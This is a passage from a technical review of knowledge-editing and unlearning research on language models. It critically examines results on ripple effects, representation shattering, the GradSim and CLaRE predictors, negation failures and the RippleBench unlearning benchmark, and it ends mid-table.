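All these tests score a model's answers, but Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined how an edit changes the arrangement of its hidden states. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different random orders, each forming a ring. Each fact states which entity lies one to four steps clockwise or counterclockwise from another on one of the rings, which gives 24 relations across the three rings. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on sequences of these facts.

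The trained model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts. It did about as well on relations that the training data never stated but that followed from their opposites, such as a clockwise step from a counterclockwise one. When the researchers projected its hidden states onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then used ROME to replace single correct facts with false ones, placing the new answer one to four steps from the old one on the ring. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. The table gives averages for one of the rings that the edit did not target.

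| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall, in percentage points | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Inserting a single false fact could destroy most of the model's knowledge, including facts in a ring that the edit wasn't supposed to affect. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy loss. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering and argue that it causes the loss of accuracy, though they don't claim a formal proof.

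The interference formula suggests that distortion and lost accuracy could instead both result from the size of the edit. A more distant answer probably requires a larger value change, which shifts every overlapping fact further. Comparing edits of equal size that distort the ring to different degrees would help separate the two explanations. The toy model is also an extreme case, with only two layers and thousands of closely related entities.

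To test the effect in a pretrained model, the researchers used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states arrange the months of the year in a ring. They inserted 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Results were similar for Mamba, which has a different architecture.

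Because this check used 36 edits, it doesn't show that a single edit can shatter a pretrained model. The edits also included three different answers for each starting month. If MEMIT took the month's name as the subject, it had to store all three answers under the same key, as in the "John Smith" batches, and that conflict may have caused some of the damage.

### How far the results extend to newer models

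The evidence from newer models is strongest for the same-subject problem, which Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The CounterFact+ results cover only GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. The largest model in any of these editing tests was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to it, its neighborhood score fell from 81.6 to 70.8 percent, a slightly larger drop than GPT-J's. This doesn't suggest that size alone protects a model, although Hu and colleagues found less overlap in larger ones.

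*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements of keys, using 200 examples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Keys for the same fact had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 when the prompt changed from a statement to a question or an instruction. Keys for different subjects had cosines averaging about 0.04, even without whitening. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues had found no such tendency in unwhitened keys from Llama 3 models, but they measured the last layer, and edits are made in much earlier layers.

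Liu and colleagues argue that whitening is unnecessary and even harmful. It amplifies directions in which keys vary little, and small differences between a statement and a question can lie in those directions. When the researchers made several joint edits to one subject, changing the prompt's form changed the edit's effect by an average of 26.1 with whitening and 17.4 without it. The model could tolerate a change of only about 23.3 before it lost the new answer, so an edit made with whitening could work for a statement but fail for the matching question.

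Removing the whitening may still let an edit affect some other subjects. Even when the average cosine is 0.04, a few pairs can overlap much more, like the ones Hu and colleagues found, and an edit is most likely to damage the facts in those pairs.

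## Predicting which facts will move, and where logic and similarity part

The interference formula gives how strongly an edit affects another fact, but not whether that fact should change. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence should change too, but his date of birth should not. Two groups of researchers have proposed measures that predict, before an edit, which other facts will move, but neither measure accounts for which facts should.

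### What an edit ought to change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts up to two steps away from the edited one. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules for 54 relations to work out what follows from each edit. One rule is that siblings have the same mother. The table shows the six tests for an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

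| Test | Example question | Right result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Changes to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Changes to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Changes to include Carminowe |
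| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

The edits cover 2,000 facts that were new to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. The random and popular edits replace a true answer with a false one. Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer to a direct question afterward, and they used only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Failed edits and gaps in the model's knowledge therefore can't explain low scores.

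The scores were low all the same. The next table gives the accuracy of three editors on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. (MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into small edits.)

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
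| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The edited models got most of the questions wrong, both where the answer should have changed and where it should have stayed the same. The exception was questions that referred to the subject by an alias, where accuracy was at least 86.8 percent for every model and editor. Two names for one person probably have similar representations, so an edit that spreads by similarity would also reach the alias, as it logically should.

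When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for random facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a well-known subject has more consequences that the model would have to update.

In most failures, the edit changed the model's output but didn't produce the answer that logic required. Of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA 7B gave after ROME edits, only 20.5 percent were the old answer. Another 45 percent were non-answers such as "unknown", and 34.5 percent were another wrong object or unrelated text.

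The models could draw many of the inferences when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Average accuracy was higher than with ROME, by 29 points for LLaMA and by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from how a weight edit stores a fact rather than from the reasoning the questions require.

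### Newer editors on the same question

Later editing methods still miss most consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits scores for AlphaEdit on 100 single edits to popular subjects. Accuracy was 100 percent for aliases, 48 percent for compositionality I and 21 percent for logical generalization. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero on compositionality II.

These editors attach the new value to the key at the subject's last token, which may explain the zero. A question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the word "Prince", so no token in it produces that key directly. To use the new value, the model would have to work out who the founder is and then form a similar key at an edited layer.

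In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes together. They applied single edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J with five editing methods and tested the facts related to each edit.

| Editor | Facts that should change and did so correctly | Facts that should stay the same but changed |
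|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, edits correctly changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but they were about as likely to break a fact as to update one. AlphaEdit, which aims to protect existing knowledge, had the second-highest rate of wanted changes and the highest rate of damage. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to bring in related facts, had the best rate of both. Huang and colleagues assembled their own test facts, so their higher rate of wanted changes doesn't show progress over the *SUIT* results.

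### Similar gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict ripple effects from gradients. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two answers' probabilities:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the fact to edit, *y* is a related fact, *q* is a prompt and *a* is its answer before the edit. In one example, *x* has the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and the answer "United States", while *y* has the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and the answer "English". If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step that makes "United States" less likely also makes "English" less likely, as the kernel formula implies.

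That doesn't determine which answer replaces "English". If an edit makes DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, Qin and colleagues expect the model to name Arabic as his language, but the formula contains only the old answers. The cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients. If two facts have the same GradSim but one has a gradient ten times as long, that fact responds ten times as strongly to the same small step. ROME and MEMIT also calculate their weight changes differently from an ordinary training step, so the link to GradSim had to be tested.

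The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with both methods and tested them on the related questions from RippleEdits. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and counted how many contained the correct new answer. They also measured the gain in that answer's log probability, alone and as a fraction of the gain for the edited fact. GradSim correlated with these measures in every combination of model and editor, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship).

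The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two distant clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one. The correlation of 0.85 may therefore reflect a rough division between facts that moved and facts that didn't, more than a fine ranking.

For facts that should have stayed the same, GradSim showed no significant correlation with the change in log probability. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure is specific to wanted ripple effects, but it seriously limits GradSim's use to a developer who wants to know what an edit will break. One possible reason for the result is that all these questions concern the edited subject, so the edit shifts them all by nearly the full amount. In that case, something elsewhere in the model must determine which answers survive.

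### Negated questions

The DiCaprio edit also changed answers it should have left alone. The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across the test facts, the edited answer's probability changed almost proportionally in the plain and negated versions. The paper's abstract associates such failures with very low GradSim, but measurements in the body show very high similarity between plain and negated facts. This high similarity is expected if similar gradients make facts move together regardless of logic.

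This is partly because the word "not" comes after the subject. ROME and MEMIT therefore add the same value change at the subject's last token with or without "not", and any difference between the two prompts' outputs must come from later processing.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested negation with nine newer editors on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. They also reversed the test by inserting a negated statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then giving the plain prompt. The table shows how often Llama 3, once edited with AlphaEdit, gave the answer named in the edit. Lower is better in the last two columns.

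| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

On CounterFact, an edit stating that Darrieux's language was not English would usually have made the model answer "English". On WikiCounterfact, however, the edited Llama 3 models gave the forbidden answer to only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. An unedited model might also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", so some of the failures on the other datasets may come from a general weakness with negation.

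In a second test from the same paper, which avoids negation, the model judges whether the edited statement is true or false, so the correct answer is a word that the edit did not make more likely. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 on CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 93.4 percent of direct prompts but judged only 37.3 percent of the same statements correctly.

### The edited answer in the wrong place

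After the DiCaprio edit, the models also tended to answer "Syria" to the question about his language. Qin and colleagues call this an over-ripple error. For such questions, they found that the gradient for the edit's new answer ("Syria") was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for the correct answer ("Arabic") was.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. In its example, the edit names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. The table gives the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the edit's new answer on questions where that answer would be wrong.

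| Example question | Unedited | After MEMIT | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 33% | 54% |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3% | 26% | 41% |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The new answer spread to other questions about the edited subject but hardly at all to other subjects with the same relation, as the overlap between keys would predict. After ROME edits, the average probability of the correct answer to questions like the university one rose from 5 to 18 percent, so the edits carried over to some of their consequences. But the probability of the name from the edit also rose, to 41 percent, and that name often outranked the correct answer, so a test that counts only correct top answers would miss the improvement.

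### The same fact in another language

Translating a question doesn't change its answer, so an edit made in English should also hold in Chinese. Qin and colleagues tested this with Baichuan, a bilingual model, and found that edits in one language seldom carried over to the other. The GradSim values were mostly close to zero, meaning that the gradients for the two versions barely overlapped.

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts into a 7-billion-parameter model, in either English or Catalan, and tested the facts in both languages. Many names are spelled the same in both. When a subject's name consisted of the same tokens in both languages, the edit usually carried over to the other language, though with a smaller margin between the new and old answers. When at most half of the tokens were shared,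 it carried over much less well. A different spelling can give the subject a different key, and the edit then has less effect.

### Similar hidden states

Comparing gradients takes a lot of memory, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a cheaper measure called CLaRE. It runs each fact's prompt through the model and takes the hidden state at the subject's last token in one layer, *L*. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of these vectors:

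$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos\big(h_i^{L}, h_j^{L}\big)$$

For *L*, the researchers chose the last layer that earlier work had identified as important for recalling facts. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. For Llama 3, each stored fact takes about 16 kilobytes with CLaRE and 32 gigabytes with GradSim. CLaRE's smaller storage size made it possible to compare all 11,427 facts in their collection with one another, about 65 million pairs.

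To test the measure, they took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of the three models, edited one fact in each pair and recorded how much the other changed. They repeated this with five editors: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE. They quantified the change in two ways, by the length of the difference between the logit vectors before and after the edit and by the size of the change in the old answer's log probability. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editors.

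| Model | Logit change: CLaRE | Logit change: GradSim | Log probability change: CLaRE | Log probability change: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE predicted the size of the change better than GradSim in all 30 comparisons. Pairs of facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7 barely affected each other, but above that the changes grew sharply and varied more. Most pairs in the collection scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so an edit should leave most other facts nearly unchanged. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their overlap values, most of which were close to zero.

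### How far to trust the CLaRE scores

Both measures of change ignore direction. If an edit lowers an answer's probability from 80 to 20 percent, the log probability changes by 1.39, and a rise from 20 to 80 percent counts as the same amount. A fact that the edit correctly changed can thus look the same as one that it damaged. Adding the same number to every logit also counts as a change under the logit measure, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. CLaRE can therefore give a developer a list of facts to check after an edit, but it can't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

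The choice of pairs probably makes the correlations stronger than they would be in ordinary use. Baser and colleagues selected pairs that covered a wide range of logit changes in a trial with AlphaEdit. A random sample would contain mostly pairs with low scores and tiny changes, which are much harder to rank. The comparison with GradSim is more reliable than the correlations because both measures were tested on the same pairs. It still doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, who reported high correlations for changes that logic required.

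The paper also contains a second, generally lower set of correlations with the logit change for the same layers and editors. For Llama 3, the newest of the three models, they range from 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88. These are still well above the figures for GradSim, but the difference between the two sets makes it uncertain how strong the relationship is in Llama 3.

A high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list this among six examples of minimal effects, though the other five are larger. In Llama 3, editing Germany's official language to English changed the log probability of "Polish" as the language of Poland by 1.43, which is a factor of about four if these are natural logarithms.

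Whitening might explain some of these exceptions. Hu and colleagues found the overlap between facts in whitened keys, whereas CLaRE compares unwhitened hidden states. Those states can be similar even when an edit to one fact barely affects the other. Scoring the same pairs with the interference formula would show whether it predicts the exceptions better, but Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE only with GradSim. They also note that their results are correlations and don't establish that overlapping hidden states cause the changes.

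### Where logic and similarity part

Edits wrongly change similar facts that don't logically depend on the edited one, and fail to change dissimilar facts that do. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations inside the model, and that links between facts in a knowledge graph matter only to the extent that they coincide with those correlations.

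Two facts can have a high CLaRE score without being logically related. When Baser and colleagues connected every pair of facts in GPT-J that scored above 0.7, one cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its connections joined facts about different subjects. Kate Winslet's citizenship was connected to 1,257 other facts, few of which can depend on where she is a citizen. These connections are predictions of risk, not measured damage.

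Greater similarity doesn't reliably help the wanted changes either. Huang and colleagues divided their edits into three equal groups by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of the facts around it. The closer the keys were, the more the edits damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness and could become less common when the keys were very close. The researchers attribute this to conflicting targets, which also affected the "John Smith" edits. For example, DiCaprio's citizenship and language have nearly the same key, but after the edit one should yield "Syria" and the other "Arabic".

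For most editors, wanted changes were more common where gradient similarity was high, and its link to damage was weaker, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' findings. A third measure, how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay the same were clustered, gave the clearest warning of damage. Tight clusters suffered more damage without a comparable gain in wanted changes. These results are also correlations, since the researchers didn't vary any of the three properties directly.

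Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested consequences much further from the edit, using Llama 3.3 70B. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit generally failed to carry the false facts over to such tasks, even though the researchers had split each detailed description into many single-sentence edits.

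Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the false fact as true worked much better, except for facts that contradicted basic science or history. The documents came from a description that already included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned those directly. The model also mentioned the false fact too readily in answers to unrelated questions, unless each document started with a special tag and the training data included an equal number of ordinary web pages.

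For some edits, logic alone doesn't settle what should change. Another of the false facts was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't determine whether the Earth's year would have a different length or some other mechanism would keep it the same. Their descriptions include these details, whereas a one-sentence edit leaves them undefined.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't always make it apply an edit to related facts, because it may return to its old knowledge. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 after an edit that made Swedish the official language of Japan. The model recalled the new fact, but then wrote that the language was "in reality" Japanese and based the rest of its reasoning on that.

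## How damage from unlearning falls with distance from the target

Unlearning aims to remove everything a model knows about a person or subject, whereas a fact edit replaces a single answer. Unlearning usually does the most damage to other knowledge near the target. A question can be near the target because it shares the target's topic or because it asks for the same kind of information.

### How unlearning methods work, and what a retain score misses

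Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the text in the forget set less likely with each step. It keeps lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely, which can cause the squeezing effect. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version that uses the DPO loss with the forget set's answers as rejected responses and no preferred responses. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead trains the model to produce hidden states that point in a random direction on text about the target, while keeping hidden states for other text unchanged. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model's predictions on the target topic to resemble those of a model that never learned about it.

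Developers often check for side effects with one score on a general test such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Averaging over them can hide local damage. If 3 percent of the questions are close to the target and accuracy on those falls by 30 points, the overall score falls by only 0.9 points. In *RA²* (2026), two models that underwent unlearning with different amounts of retain text had similar MMLU scores, 56.6 and 55.9 percent, but scored 41.8 and 52.0 percent on a test of knowledge adjacent to the forget set.

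### RippleBench

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with a curve that shows where the damage occurs. They started from WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 seed topics. For each topic, a search system returned the 1,000 most similar articles in the English Wikipedia. Claude then extracted the main facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 distinct questions.

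The damage at distance *x* from a target *c* is the average loss of accuracy over all topics *c′* at that distance:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\big[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\big]$$

Here *U* is accuracy, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after unlearning. The main results measure closeness by the cosine similarity between article vectors, and a second version uses the article's rank in the search results. The table shows what the ranks mean for one seed topic, "Influenza B virus".

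| Rank | Examples of neighbors |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| above 500 | Berkeley DB, British Library cyberattack |

Neighbors at the same rank can be more closely related to the target for some topics than for others. Wikipedia has hundreds of articles related to influenza, but for the Hadza people of Tanzania, even the 50th neighbor may be off topic. Words with several meanings also cause errors. The neighbors of "Agent Orange" include an album and the color orange.

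A developer removing a whole subject wants *D* to be large near the target and small far from it. Some loss in between may be unavoidable, because a model can sometimes rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge.

### The shape of the curves

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that Che, Casper and colleagues had released in 2025. The original model was accurate at every distance. All eight unlearned versions lost the most accuracy close to the target, and nearly all were more accurate farther from it.

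Methods differed a lot in how quickly accuracy recovered with distance from the target. With ELM, accuracy rose smoothly as topics became less similar to the target. Representation rerouting and PB&J, which redirect or remove the target's directions in the hidden states, left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on a retain set, caused steep losses at all distances. So did TAR, which trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. On MMLU, the same eight methods had caused only minimal losses.

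The methods that suppressed the target most also tended to do the most damage far from it. Some differences between the curves may therefore reflect how much each method unlearned rather than how precisely. The curves also depend on when training stops, because accuracy under ELM fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, while accuracy under RMU kept falling.

The distant end of each curve is hard to interpret because the same article can be a neighbor of several seed topics. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different distances. The 900th neighbor of anthrax may be the third neighbor of another seed topic, and the models had unlearned the whole subject, not just anthrax. Some of the losses at large distances could therefore be losses near another target. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each question only at its smallest distance, which would remove this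 problem, but kept all the distances for simplicity.

The answer key adds another uncertainty, because the correct answer is C for 44.1 percent of the questions and A for only 10.2 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models that answer the same questions, but that is true only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. Without using any knowledge, a badly damaged model would score 44 percent if it always chose C and 10 percent if it always chose A.

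### Human checks and other base models

To check the pipeline, 61 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave more than 5,200 responses on the easier WMDP-Bio questions and on a parallel set that the same pipeline built from 100 common school topics.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two topics is closer to the seed topic? | 85–97% agreement with the ranking when one topic was very close and the other distant |
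| Can workers answer the question with the extracted facts in view? | 71–76% correct, against 46–48% without the facts |
| Which of four topics is an article about? | 85–90% correct |
| Which of four topics does a question test? | 85–99.5% correct by majority vote |

When both topics were far from the seed topic, agreement with the ranking fell to chance. The ranking therefore separates near topics from distant ones but is of little use for ordering the distant ones. The questions did not get noticeably harder with distance, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain why the damage decreases.

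The researchers also compared base models and found that ELM produced nearly identical curves on Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. They say the same of RMU for all four, but their experiments used RMU only on Llama and Zephyr. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the four models are less independent than they seem. The ELM result still suggests that the method matters more than the base model, but two methods are too few to establish a general rule.

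### What the distance measures

The distances in RippleBench measure how similar two Wikipedia articles are in the embeddings of bge-base-en, a separate model built for text search, not how much the topics overlap inside Llama. Two topics can be close by one measure and far apart by the other, just as output vectors, hidden states and gradients can give different similarities within a single model. The curves show that damage fades as topics become less similar, but not that overlap in the unlearned model causes this pattern. Rinberg and colleagues designed the pipeline to accept any measure of distance, so the same questions could also test whether damage follows similarity between Llama's own hidden states.

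### Nearest neighbors that survived

The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying concepts. If so, unlearning can damage unrelated knowledge while leaving much of the knowledge closest to the target intact. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score would overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

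The gap may also arise because WMDP-Bio tests specialist knowledge, while RippleBench tests the main facts in an encyclopedia article. A method that removed the dangerous details and kept the general facts would produce a gap, which would be the desired result. The human checks don't rule this out, because they compared the difficulty of RippleBench questions at different distances, not the difficulty of RippleBench and WMDP questions. Part of the gap also comes from measuring distance by rank, which can make even very similar topics look well separated. The gap is much smaller with cosine similarity as the distance measure.

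### Similarity inside the unlearned model

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) compared facts by the model's own representations. Its benchmark removes single facts taken from the databases Wikidata and ConceptNet and checks other facts about the same subject. After removing Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, it might check his birthplace. The objects of the two facts (here the prize and the birthplace) must be more than three links apart in the database, so that the model can't infer one from the other.

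Their own method combines NPO with training on related facts that the model should keep. After unlearning, they divided the retained facts into quarters by average cosine similarity to the forgotten ones. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61). For Llama 3 8B, they also report that the average probability fell from 0.92 to 0.85 over all retained facts and from 0.94 to 0.79 over the forgotten facts. The difference of 0.10 between the two quarters is sizable compared with these drops of 0.07 and 0.15.

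This test is weaker evidence than Dahal and colleagues suggest when they write that damage "strongly aligns" with similarity. They report probabilities after unlearning but not the starting values for each quarter, so the most similar facts may have been harder for the model before unlearning. Damage also may not rise steadily with similarity. If the quarters come from the same run as the overall average of 0.85, the two middle quarters must have averaged about 0.90, which is higher than the least similar quarter. The similarities also span a narrow range. Tomihari's average for different samples in Pythia-2.8B was also 0.61, so even the most similar quarter in this test was not unusually close.

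Dahal and colleagues support their result with a lemma about how far hidden states move. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the hidden state of a forgotten fact, *z<sub>j</sub>* for that of another fact and Δθ for the weight change, it states that

$$\lVert \Delta z_j \rVert \ge \lVert \Delta z_i \rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

The constant *L* limits how quickly a prompt's sensitivity to weight changes can vary with its hidden state. If the forgotten fact's hidden state moves by 10 units and *L* times the size of the weight change is 2, the hidden state of a fact 3 units away must move by at least 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 units. For a fact 5 or more units away, the lower limit is zero or negative, so the lemma doesn't guarantee any movement.

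The lemma shows that unlearning must move the hidden states of very close neighbors at least slightly, though a hidden state can move without changing the answer. The lemma sets no upper limit on movement, so it can't support the paper's claim that distant facts are safe. It also assumes that prompts with close hidden states respond similarly to weight changes, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

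### When the form of the question matters more than its topic

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that forgetting a person did more damage to questions that shared only their form with the forgotten ones than to questions about related people. The usual expectation is that related people will be affected most. They made Llama 3 8B Instruct forget ten public figures, using 150 questions, and then tested three groups of other questions. If the target were J. K. Rowling, the first group would cover closely linked people, such as Daniel Radcliffe, and the second would cover people in the same profession, such as Ian McEwan. The third would contain questions of the same form about other subjects, such as "When was X born?"

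To measure form, GPT-4o replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder. The researchers then counted the edits needed to turn one masked question into another. Same-form questions had a similarity of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and questions in the other two groups had at most 0.4. They tuned each unlearning method to forget about equally well, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in RippleBench. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost in each group. (The third method trains the model to reply "I don't know".)

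| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Same-form questions had the largest losses with every method, but by only 3 to 9 points over the next-worst group. The other two groups also lost at least 42 percent. No control group differed from the forgotten questions in both form and topic, so it's unclear how much of that loss came from related topics and how much from general damage to the model. Topic probably matters somewhat, because questions that shared both form and topic with the forgotten ones had the largest losses of all.

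Chang and Lee report the same pattern for TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, but the scores in their appendix don't support it. With gradient ascent, scores fell 35 percent on same-form questions and 42 percent on questions about other authors. Scores also fell more on questions about other authors with DPO and "I don't know" training, and the two groups tied with NPO. The column labels may be swapped. Each group had only 34 questions.

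Another test compared questions of the same form about different kinds of subjects. With gradient ascent, scores fell 51 percent on questions about people and 84 percent on questions about companies, even though all the forgotten subjects were people. The table gives identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in four of the five categories, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may be wrong. If they are right, they are strong evidence against topic as the main cause of the damage.

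### Wording or the kind of fact

In this design, questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. "When was X born?", for example, always asks for a birth date. To separate wording from content, Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, and the same-form group still lost about 2 to 9 points more. If the exact words were responsible, rewording would have closed the gap, so the shared relation between subject and answer is a more likely cause.

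ROME edits act at the subject's last token and spread mainly to other facts about the same subject. When Liu and colleagues applied the edits at the relation's last token, they reached other subjects with the same relation. The facts most at risk therefore depend on where in the prompt the method acts, and unlearning by training can change how the model processes the whole question.

Some evidence suggests that the model's geometry reflects this kind of closeness. Chang and Lee found that during gradient ascent, the gradients of same-form questions grew faster than those of other questions. But they measured only gradient lengths, while one example's effect on another depends on the inner product of their gradients. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a model forget the full names of invented authors. In the model's hidden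 states and gradients, the forgotten questions were closer to questions about other authors' full names than to different questions about the same authors. The closer questions again shared both form and relation with the forgotten ones, so this result can't separate the two.

### What this means for the choice of retain data

Chang and Lee also varied the retain data. The next table shows the scores from their appendix, averaged over the four unlearning methods, each combined with two ways of training on the retain set. Higher scores are better.

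| Retain data | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
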